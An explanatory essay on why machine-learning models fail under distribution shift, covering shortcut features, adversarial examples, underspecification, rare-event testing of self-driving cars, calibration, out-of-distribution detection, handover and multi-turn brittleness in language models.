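Until somebody has measured a model's accuracy where it is in use, the features it relies on are some of the best evidence about how well it will do there. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, considers a COVID-19 model that took a shortcut by relying partly on the empty space above patients' shoulders. Vandenburgh argues that trusting this model is like reading the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right. Some philosophers reply that relying on odd features matters only if it makes a model less accurate in practice, which is reasonable once that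 accuracy has been measured.

### Patterns that people cannot see

A careful person could notice grass or a metal token, but *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) showed that networks also learn from patterns that people cannot see. The paper explains adversarial examples, which are images that attackers alter imperceptibly to fool classifiers, in terms of what networks learn during ordinary training.

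Take a task with two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and a feature $f$ that assigns a number to each image. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does so after the most damaging small change $\delta$ that an attacker could make:

$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0, \qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} \, y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

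Ordinary training minimizes error on unaltered images, so it favors useful features whether or not they are robust.

In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues imperceptibly altered each training image in CIFAR-10 until an existing classifier assigned it to a different class, then labeled the image with that class. All the new labels look wrong to a person. In one version, the new class depended on the old one, so every cat might be labeled a deer. Anyone who learned from the visible content of these images would call cats deer and mislabel almost every ordinary image.

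A network trained on these subtly altered, relabeled images still classified 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly, where guessing gets 10%. When the new labels were random, the figure was 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after normal training. The networks must have learned mostly from the imperceptible changes, so those changes contained patterns found in real images of cats and deer, and these patterns alone were enough to train a fairly good classifier.

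Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 33.4% and 62.0%. But they dispute that such patterns explain every attack, which Ilyas and colleagues had left open. If an attack exploits a pattern in the data, it should also affect other networks that learned from the same data. To test this, Crawford and colleagues trained four more networks with the same design and data, changing only the random numbers used in training. At the weakest attack strength, 64% of the successful attacks on the original network had little effect on the other four. At eight times that strength, that share fell to 0.2%. This suggests that many weak attacks exploit flaws specific to one network.

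Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many of the hidden patterns are small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) look for the cause inside the network instead. Through superposition, a network can store more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. An attacker can then disturb one feature by slightly changing many others that overlap with it. In small artificial networks, more overlap generally meant more vulnerability, and training against attacks reduced the overlap. For a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could show only that training against attacks reduced the overlap, and their evidence was indirect.

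The two explanations may be compatible. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave small networks 100 features, of which 70 were faint and meant to be non-robust. Training against attacks made the networks drop exactly those 70, leaving fewer features to overlap. This is weak support for compatibility, because the attack was several times larger than any faint feature could be, so keeping them had little benefit. The dispute over what makes attacks possible does not affect the evidence that ordinary training picks up patterns invisible to people, which Crawford and colleagues have replicated.

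### Underspecification

Crawford and colleagues' networks shared a design and a dataset but had different flaws. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats such differences as a general cause of failure. A task is underspecified if many models fit the data and pass the tests equally well but behave differently in use.

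The shelter can show how this happens. Suppose that in its photographs every cat is on the table, every dog is on the floor, and the ears are always visible. Let $x_1$ be $+1$ for cat ears and $-1$ for dog ears, and let $x_2$ be $+1$ for the table and $-1$ for the floor. A simple model computes

$$w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

and answers "cat" if the result is positive. Because $x_1 = x_2$ in every photograph, the result is always $(w_1 + w_2)\,x_1$, and only the sum of the weights matters. Weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 give identical results on all the training and test photographs. For a dog on a table, however, $x_1 = -1$ and $x_2 = +1$. Weights of 2 and 0 give $-2$, which is correct. Weights of 0 and 2 give $+2$, so the model calls the dog a cat.

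Gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot determine how the model should weight the two features. It changes each weight in proportion to the corresponding feature, and because the features are equal here, both weights change by the same amount at every step. The difference $w_1 - w_2$ therefore keeps its random initial value, even with a million more photographs of cats on tables and dogs on floors.

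When the two features predict equally well, chance determines which models rely on the background. In the earlier case, where the background was right 98% of the time and the ears 90%, every well-trained model has this fault because training favors the background.

D'Amour and colleagues give an example from epidemiology in which the model is exactly correct and its forecasts still fail. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$ per day, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts are enough to estimate only this difference, not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. A disease with $\beta = 0.5$ and $D = 4$ grows at 0.25 per day, and so does one with $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 20$. But in the standard model, about 15% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and about 53% at the peak of the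 second. In simulations by D'Amour and colleagues, models that fit the early data equally well predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

They then looked for the same problem in working systems. They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. They also ran the last stage of training 30 times for BiT, a larger network that had already learned from 300 million images. They tested the copies on ordinary images, on images with severe artificial damage, and on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of familiar objects in varied settings. The last two are stress tests, which check how a model behaves under a particular change. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation among copies in parentheses.

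| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Fifty copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed were almost equally accurate on ordinary images, but their accuracy varied about 20 times as much on pixelated ones. Accuracy on ordinary images did not predict which copy would do better on damaged ones. The seed explains only a small part of the failure, though, because pixelation lowered their average accuracy by about 56 points, while the copies typically differed from each other by two or three. D'Amour and colleagues call changing the seed a conservative test, since other arbitrary choices might produce models that differ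 more.

Differences between copies mattered more in some other tasks. Ten networks trained to detect diabetic eye disease gave similar results on images from familiar cameras but differed more on images from a type of camera absent from training. The team also made 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to rate how similar two sentences are. The versions did this about equally well, and their ratings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with people's ratings. But they differed widely in how strongly they associated occupations with men or women. The correlation between those associations and the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A developer who trained one version and checked only its similarity ratings would not know how strongly it linked occupations to gender.

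A third example used simple formulas that predict eye pressure from a person's genes. Many genetic variants occur together, so the team could swap one for another and build 1,000 formulas that did about equally well on British patients. The formulas' ranking on those patients was only weakly correlated with their ranking on patients from other backgrounds (a correlation of 0.135).

### Whether broader data remove the problem

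More varied data should help, because a shortcut that fails on part of the training set predicts less accurately overall. But if the shelter adds photographs in which the background carries no information, the background still predicts better than the ears until those photographs make up more than a sixth of the total.

The BiT results suggest that scale and variety bring large gains. BiT's accuracy was 10 points higher than ResNet-50's on ordinary images, but 26 points higher on ObjectNet and 36 points higher on pixelated images. BiT was also a bigger network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. Its copies still diverged from one another, and on low-contrast images and ObjectNet they diverged more than the ResNet-50 copies did.

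Adding data sources can also add shortcuts, as it did when Zech and colleagues pooled two hospitals with very different rates of pneumonia. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) describes COVID-19 detectors trained on richer collections of X-rays than earlier studies had used. The detectors were accurate on images from sources they had seen but poor on images from new ones. The networks could pick up on differences between X-ray machines or in how patients were positioned.

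Performance can drop only slightly when the training and test data come from different sources. *Dual-domain adversarial learning and feature constraint for unsupervised anomaly detection* describes a detector of abnormal chest X-rays that scored 83.1 out of 100 on ROC-AUC when trained on data from the same source as the test images, and 81.3 when trained on a different dataset. This result covers only one pair of datasets, but the comparison is fair because both versions were tested on the same images.

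### What changes in training achieve

Another approach is to train on several sources and favor features that predict the label equally well in all of them. This works only if the shortcut predicts the label better in some sources than in others. If every hospital treats collapsed lungs with chest tubes, the tube predicts a collapsed lung equally well in all of them, and the model can still rely on it.

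Methods designed for shifting data have had mixed results. Piratla developed several that improved on ordinary training in certain settings, but reports that performance can still "vary drastically" when the data change. Blanchet and colleagues cite four studies in which such methods lost a notable amount of performance under realistic conditions, which fits the WILDS results. Piratla adds that few features may work in every setting, so a model built for all settings may be less accurate in any one of them.

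The clearest measured success is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network throughout training and teach it to answer correctly anyway. Ilyas and colleagues had proposed changing the data instead, by rebuilding the training images to contain mainly the features an adversarially trained network uses and then training normally. Crawford and colleagues compared the two methods. The figures are percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Attack strength is the most an attack may change any pixel, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

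| Method | No attack | Strength 3 | Strength 8 | Strength 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.1 | 3.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary training on rebuilt images | 84.5 | 42.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Adversarial training | 87.8 | 83.2 | 61.6 | 14.2 |

Training on the rebuilt images protected networks against weak attacks but gave almost no protection against stronger ones. Crawford and colleagues found that these networks again relied on non-robust features, apparently because robust features partly consist of non-robust ones. Adversarial training protected networks much better, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about six percentage points and still failed against sufficiently strong attacks. None of these results measures accuracy in a new hospital or against a new background.

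### What stress tests can find

Stress tests can reveal a problem before a system is in use. D'Amour and colleagues recommend them, and their own tests found differences that ordinary test scores did not show. But the ResNet-50 copies that did well on one kind of image damage did not reliably do well on another. A developer who trained 50 copies and kept the one that handled pixelated images best might therefore have one that is no better than the rest on blurred images. The team calls designing tests that cover the possible failures "a major challenge", in a passage quoted in Discover's *Google Reveals Major Hidden Weakness In Machine Learning*.

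Blanchet and colleagues propose a more systematic search, which calculates the smallest change in the data that would raise a model's error to a chosen level, counting both altered records and changes in the mix of cases. Researchers can use it to compare two models without naming a specific failure in advance. They must still decide how to weigh one kind of change against another, and the smallest harmful change on that scale may not be the one that occurs.

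When a task is underspecified, information from outside the original data can resolve the ambiguity. Epidemiologists estimate $D$ by studying how long patients remain infectious, then calculate $\beta$ from the early growth rate. If the shelter's developers suspected that the background mattered, they could add some photographs of dogs on tables so that ears and background were no longer equally good predictors.

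## Rare situations and confident mistakes

Developers can add photographs of dogs on tables only if somebody thinks of that case. Many situations that arise in use are so rare that nobody thinks of them and no test set contains them. These situations, which engineers call the long tail, hardly matter individually but are common when taken together.

Suppose there are 50,000 kinds of odd situation on the road, such as a mattress sliding off a truck or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and that a car meets each kind once every ten million miles on average. The car then meets some odd situation about every 200 miles. A million miles of test driving would include about 5,000 odd situations, but the chance of meeting any particular kind would be $1-e^{-0.1}$, or about 10%. Even if the developers fixed every problem they saw, about 45,000 kinds would remain untested, and the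 car would still meet one of them about every 220 miles.

### What average accuracy leaves out

Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, argue that average accuracy hides failures in rare situations. It gives every example the same weight, so common situations dominate the score. It ignores context, so a stop-sign detector scores the same whether or not there are cyclists near the signs it misses. It also counts every error equally, however serious, as in the fire alarm example. A system with 99% accuracy can therefore have severe faults within the remaining 1%.

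In a hypothetical set of 10,000 objects in street scenes, 100 are people. The penalty is 1 for missing a tin can and 10,000 for missing a person.

| Detector | Objects missed | Accuracy | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 cans | 99% | 100 |
| B | 100 people | 99% | 1,000,000 |
| C | 50 people | 99.5% | 500,000 |

A developer who goes by accuracy picks C, which misses half of the people.

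Rostamzadeh and colleagues want developers to borrow from software engineering, where testers write cases for particular conditions and rank failures by severity. They also recommend testing a model together with the rest of the system, since errors in several parts can compound. The paper makes an argument but reports no experiment. Its example of a rare disaster, a security flaw in computer chips called Meltdown, is also an odd choice. Meltdown is dangerous because attackers can seek it out, which is not true of a mattress on the road. Still, the arithmetic above doesn't depend on the example. The bigger limitation is that developers can't learn how often a system will fail in use from the fact that it passes every test case.

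### The rule of three

To put a number on rare failures, developers can run many trials and count. Suppose a system gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$ per trial, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} = \frac{2.996}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

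Detector A found all 100 people, but by the rule of three it could still miss up to 3% of people in general. A system with a higher miss rate would have had less than a 5% chance of finding all 100. This doesn't mean that the true miss rate has a 95% chance of being below 3%.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car's death rate is no higher, its makers would need $2.996/(1.09\times10^{-8})$, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

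Less serious events happen more often, so testing for them takes fewer miles. The mileages in the last column below allow for failures during the test and give the cars an 80% chance of passing if they are 20% safer than human drivers.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles to show a rate no higher | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
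| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Driving 275 million miles without a death is a hard test even for a safe fleet. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of passing, while one twice as safe has a 22% chance and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it may be impossible to gauge the cars' safety accurately until a great many are on the road, which means the public would be taking part in the test.

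### When the software changes

The calculation treats all 275 million miles as trials of one system. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher whom Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, calls this assumption "invariance in a system and the way it is used". But companies often update their cars' software and drive them in new cities and seasons.

According to *Certified Control* (2021), any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence. That sounds too strict for a small repair to an ordinary program, where an engineer can often show that the braking code is untouched. But retraining a neural network can change all of its weights. Like the copies of ResNet-50, the old and new versions could have similar average scores but different weaknesses, so the new one might fail in a situation that the old one handled. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly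 concludes that data from earlier versions probably can't support a claim about a learned component, because nobody can explain well enough how the component works.

If each update resets the count, test driving shows little about the safety of any one version. The hundred cars above cover about 1.8 million miles a month. With monthly updates, a version that causes no deaths has been shown only to cause fewer than about 164 per 100 million miles, which is 150 times the human rate.

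Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, offer a way to keep some of the old evidence. Their method starts from what an assessor believes before the road tests. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that Version A is 100 times safer than human drivers, perhaps because engineers have verified a simple backup system. For the other 10%, the method assumes the case that is hardest to rule out, which is that the car is barely worse than a human driver. The odds that the car is safe enough start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, which takes 69 million clean miles. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million, more than Kalra and Paddock's figure.

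Now the company releases Version B. The clean miles it needs depend on how sure the assessor is that B is no worse than A:

| Confidence that B is no worse | Further clean miles |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

At 80%, Version B needs more miles than Version A did, because the assessor had a separate reason to trust A but can trust B only for its resemblance to A. The answer therefore depends on the percentage chosen, which somebody has to justify. For a retrained network, 99% would be hard to justify.

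Changes of surroundings are a little easier, since weather and traffic records show what has changed. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) report in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* that assessors often reuse all the old evidence or none of it. In their example, a car with unchanged software moves from winter to summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand clean winter scenarios then replace only about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves simultaneous changes of software and surroundings to future work.

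### Confidence scores

Nobody can test every rare situation in advance, but a system that could detect when its answers were uncertain could flag them for review. Most classifiers output a confidence, usually the largest of a set of numbers that add up to 100%. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, if the shelter's classifier is calibrated and labels 1,000 photographs with 90% confidence, about 900 of those labels should be right.

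The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort $n$ answers into groups with similar confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\bigr|.$$

If half of a model's answers have 95% confidence and 85% accuracy, and the other half have 60% confidence and 60% accuracy, the average gap between confidence and accuracy is 5 points. Good calibration does not make a model useful. If half of a shelter's animals are cats, a program that always answers "cat" with 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

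A model can be surest where it has the least to go on. Suppose a simple classifier tells dogs from cats by ear length. Let $x$ be the length in centimeters beyond the boundary between the two, and let the confidence in "dog" be

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}}.$$

The longest-eared dog in the training data has $x = 2$, which gives 98.2% confidence that it is a dog. The classifier also labels a rabbit with $x = 6$ as a dog, with 99.9994% confidence, because the formula measures only how far an animal lies on the dog side of the boundary, not whether the classifier has ever seen anything like it.

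The standard fix, temperature scaling, divides the model's scores by a constant that developers choose using held-out data. With a constant of 2, the classifier's confidence drops to 88% for the dog and 99.8% for the rabbit. Its confidence is now lower for every image, but still higher for the rabbit than for any dog.

### Calibration after a shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of confidence estimates under distribution shift. They tested image, text and advertising models, and damaged the images in 16 ways, at five strengths each. The table gives the calibration error, in points, across the resulting 80 versions of each image collection. A quarter of the versions had a higher error than the upper quartile.

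| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

An ensemble averages the answers of several networks with different random starts, so its confidence falls when they disagree. It did best on most tests, and five networks gave most of the benefit. But every method got worse as the shift grew, and good calibration on familiar data did not guarantee good calibration elsewhere. On the advertising data, temperature scaling raised the median error from 9.7 to 11.3 points. When networks trained on handwritten digits received images that were not digits, most methods still gave confident answers.

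Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three newer image models with three older ones. On familiar ImageNet photographs, the newer models' confidence scores were too low. ConvNeXt, for example, was 86.2% accurate with a calibration error of 9.4 points, nearly all of it from underconfidence. On the rebuilt ImageNet test set, the newer models' calibration error fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while the older models' rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points.

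This is less of an advance than it seems. A shift still raised confidence relative to accuracy, but here the increase partly offset the models' initial underconfidence. Correcting that underconfidence beforehand could therefore make calibration worse after a shift. For EVA, another of the newer models, temperature scaling added 3.4 points of calibration error on the most heavily damaged images. The improvement also didn't carry over to medicine. When Hekler and colleagues retrained the models on photographs of skin lesions and damaged the test images, calibration error again rose along with classification error. They suspect that the earlier robustness came from training on vast numbers of similar images.

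Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results from a broader study, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as new scanners, hospitals and camera locations. Models that started from a large pretrained network were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and ensembles of these pretrained models did best. Mixing a few photographs of unrelated textures into the recalibration data also helped single models, but often hurt ensembles. Methods designed specifically for shifts did not reliably beat simpler ones, and better calibration after a shift often came with worse calibration on familiar data.

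*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites similar findings that larger models and larger training datasets tended to improve both accuracy and calibration on unfamiliar data. Ovadia and colleagues' figures are therefore out of date for the best image models, but a developer still can't assume that a confidence score will be as reliable in a new hospital.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Developers can add a detector that flags inputs unlike the training data, rather than trusting the classifier's confidence. Some detectors still use that confidence, so they easily miss the rabbit. Others use the network's internal features or estimate how probable the input is.

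*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that most of these methods measure something other than unfamiliarity. According to the paper, even ensembles get worse at separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs as they train on more familiar data. This is consistent with Ovadia and colleagues' results, because an ensemble can be well calibrated on average and still fail to single out an unfamiliar input such as the rabbit. Pretraining on many classes generally helps models detect unfamiliar inputs.

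It is also unclear what a detector should flag. The shelter wants its classifier to cope with a slightly dark photograph and reject a black one, but nobody has decided how dark is too dark. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) describes a continuing disagreement among researchers. Some want detectors to flag only new kinds of object, while others also want them to flag changed conditions that make answers unreliable. The choice affects what researchers test. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) presents what it describes as probably the first comprehensive test of standard detectors on changed conditions.

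Unfamiliar inputs are hardest to detect when they closely resemble familiar ones. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives two examples: a dog breed absent from training and medical conditions that look alike. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) finds that the best detector depends on the kind of images, so a developer can't choose one for every use. It also reports that a photograph in a standard test collection of supposedly unfamiliar images duplicated one in ImageNet, so some published scores partly reflect faulty tests.

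Even a good detector of unfamiliar inputs is less reliable when those inputs are rare, as the disease detector was in screening. If it flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones, and one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, fewer than 2% of its alarms are right. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more unfamiliar inputs.

### Abstaining and handing over

The simplest way for a system to handle an input it has flagged is to abstain, which means giving no answer when confidence is below a threshold. If the model is calibrated, a threshold of 90% ensures that at least about 90% of the answers it gives are right.

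Ovadia and colleagues tested how well this works on a realistic problem. They trained classifiers to recognize ten classes of bacteria from their DNA, then mixed in DNA from 60 other classes. Among answers with at least 90% confidence, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time. Part of the shortfall is inevitable in such a mixture because every answer about an unknown class is wrong, and accuracy would be higher with fewer unknown bacteria. But the confidence threshold is meant to filter out those bacteria, and it let many of them through.

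Abstaining also works only when the system can do nothing without causing harm. The shelter can leave a photograph unlabeled until the afternoon, but a car at 65 miles per hour travels 95 feet every second, and braking to a halt in a fast lane is dangerous.

Some systems therefore hand over to a person. Cars with conditional automation drive themselves in certain conditions and may ask the driver to take control. If the driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the scene and steer, the car travels nearly 480 feet in that time. Office workers have more time, but they may defer to the tool they are supposed to check, and the detector above would send them more than 50 false alarms for every real one. Confident mistakes are worse because they trigger no handover.

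Records of handovers are weak evidence of how well handovers protect people. California publishes figures that people use to calculate how many miles test cars drive between disengagements, which are moments when a human driver takes over. But *Certified Control* notes that some disengagements have nothing to do with safety. Zhao and colleagues also reject projecting a falling disengagement rate forward to argue that a car is safe.

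They put more hope in a separate backup that does not rely on machine learning and is simple enough for engineers to verify, such as a system that brings the car to a safe stop. This backup does not depend on the main system detecting its own errors, but it must cover the failures that the main system actually has. Zhao and colleagues point out that these failures change whenever the learned part changes.

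## Whether large general-purpose models are less brittle

Most of the systems described so far learned one task from one collection of data. Developers of large language models instead train a network to predict what comes next in an enormous range of text, and often images, then tune it to follow instructions. Users describe a task in a message, called a prompt, and the same model may write code, read a scan or plan a trip. If systems fail on inputs unlike their training data, training on such a wide range of data should make them less brittle.

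### The case for scale

A current model can sort the animal shelter's photographs without training on any of them. Moving the intake desk outdoors hardly affects its accuracy, and it can identify a toad because it isn't limited to two answers. It can also easily recognize a cow on a beach, a standard failure for image classifiers in the 2010s.

The long-tail example suggests why. After a million miles of test driving, about 45,000 of the 50,000 kinds of odd situation had not yet appeared. By the same calculation, about 18,400 would remain unseen after 10 million miles, and about two after 100 million. Some real situations are rarer than others, and the rarest would take much longer to appear, but far more data can still remove many of the surprises.

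Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, prove a version of the claim for a simplified, one-layer relative of a language model. The model sees $N$ worked examples in its prompt and has to infer the rule behind them, while an adversary may shift the distribution of tasks by a distance of up to $\rho$. The expected error is then at most

$$R_0 + C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt{N}} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\right),$$

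where $R_0$ is the error without the adversary, $d$ is the number of input features and $m$ measures the model's capacity. While the term with $m$ dominates, a model with four times the capacity tolerates about twice the shift. The next term does not contain $m$, so for a very large model this guarantee stops improving unless the prompt also includes more examples. Results from 21 real models fit the theory only in a qualitative way, and the largest had 7 billion adjustable numbers, far fewer than the leading models have.

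The best direct evidence is about changes in phrasing. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) reworded each of 600 tasks, such as writing a function or querying a database, as a list of short points. The three weakest of the 15 models they tested kept 86% to 92% of their original scores, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the strongest, kept 98% and 100%.

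*MIRAGE* (2026) tests whether assistants still use evidence from earlier in a conversation as the state of that conversation changes. GPT-5 succeeded in all three states in 76 of 100 cases, while the performance of five open models fell by 43% to 100%. GPT-5 sometimes used a tool to retrieve the evidence, so its size may not be the only reason it did better. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) calls large models "inherently more robust to distribution shifts" and uses one as a backup when a small, low-compute misuse detector gives an uncertain result. Roschewitz and colleagues' finding that large pretrained image models stay better calibrated after a shift also suggests that large models are more robust, as do the small losses of recent models for tables.

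### Prompts from different people

A language model's conditions can also change in ways that never affect a photograph classifier. New users ask for different things, a conversation grows long, developers add new tools, or the model works from a false description of its surroundings.

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied what happens when a model's users change. Their method, LENS, uses WildChat, a public collection of a million requests that people sent to OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. They sorted the English requests by date, place and type of user (early or late adopter, light or heavy user), then made 192 pairings of a training group with a test group.

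In one pairing, the team tuned one copy of a small language model on requests from users in Tokyo and another on requests from users in California, training both to imitate OpenAI's answers. Both copies answered the same 100 new Californian requests, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. Across all pairings and three base models, the team trained 81 models. In the table, the "outsider" is the copy tuned on a different group from the one whose requests were used in the test.

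| Difference between the groups | Similarity of their prompts | Outsider lost | Outsider won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Two random samples from the whole collection have a similarity of 0.96. The study's headline "73% average loss" is the average of the three loss rates. It measures the share of contests lost, not a drop in accuracy, so the losing answers may have been only slightly worse.

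Every type of user and every place was used for both training and testing, so the copies tuned on other groups did not lose just because some training sets were better. But the measured shift does not explain the results well. Prompts differed less between types of user than between periods, yet the copies tuned on other types of user lost twice as often as those tuned on other periods. Repetition may be one reason. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users sent many variants of the same template, so the copy tuned on the test group may have trained on near-duplicates of its test questions. In the comparison over time, the two copies trained on data from overlapping months, which would narrow the gap between them.

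In the study, the larger model did no better than the smaller one. The model with 14 billion parameters lost 89% of the comparisons between types of user, and the 7-billion version lost 88%. A company that tunes a small model on its present customers has good reason to test it again when it gains new ones. The results are weak evidence about the leading general models, which Seegmiller and Preum did not test. Both models are small by current standards, all three base models in the study date from 2024, and the team tuned each copy on at most 10,000 examples.

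### One task over several messages

Laban and colleagues' main experiment tested a different shift, and the stronger models did no better on it. One task was a school math problem about a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses two to melting every 15 minutes, and wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. A simulated user first asked only how long the boy would take, then gave the facts one message at a time. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting gets three hours, and must then abandon that answer.

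The team ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations. These are the average scores, out of 100, for GPT-4.1:

| Task | One message | One message, reworded | Several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Querying a database | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Giving commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Describing a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
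| Summarizing documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

On average, the 15 models scored 39% lower than they did when given the task in one message. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 64.5% of its one-message score, and Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model, kept 62.5%. More capable models had been almost insensitive to wording, but here they lost nearly as large a share of their scores as less capable ones.

Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times with each model, which let them separate what a model can do from how dependably it does it. If $S$ is the set of scores from repeated runs of one task, they define

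$$\text{aptitude} = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad \text{unreliability} = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S).$$

Spreading a task over several messages lowered the models' aptitude by 16% and raised their unreliability by 112%. They could often still do the task, but good and bad runs of the same task typically differed by about 50 points. Minimizing the randomness in their word choice left much of that gap.

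By the last message the model has every fact, so the comparison is fairer than it may seem, even though a person would also struggle with an incomplete question. The scoring also favors the longer conversations. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Laban and colleagues explain that a model got credit for its best answer at any point in a longer conversation, but had only one attempt when everything came in one message.

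Another of their tests measured the effect of the earlier conversation. GPT-4o averaged 76.6 on four of the tasks when the user ended the conversation by restating all the facts in a single message, and 90.9 when the same list of facts opened a new conversation. Laban and colleagues attribute the difference to the models guessing at missing facts in early answers, then building on those guesses.

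Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the effect of those early answers. They replaced each of the model's earlier replies in finished conversations with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7. Scores rose by 22 points for commands to other software but fell by 13 for code, perhaps because an earlier draft is useful when writing code. A model's own replies are therefore part of the problem, but deleting all of them is a poor way to fix it.

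### Whether newer models still get lost

Newer models lose less accuracy than older ones. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (2026) describes a rerun in which Laban's team measured a loss of 33%, down from 39%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%.

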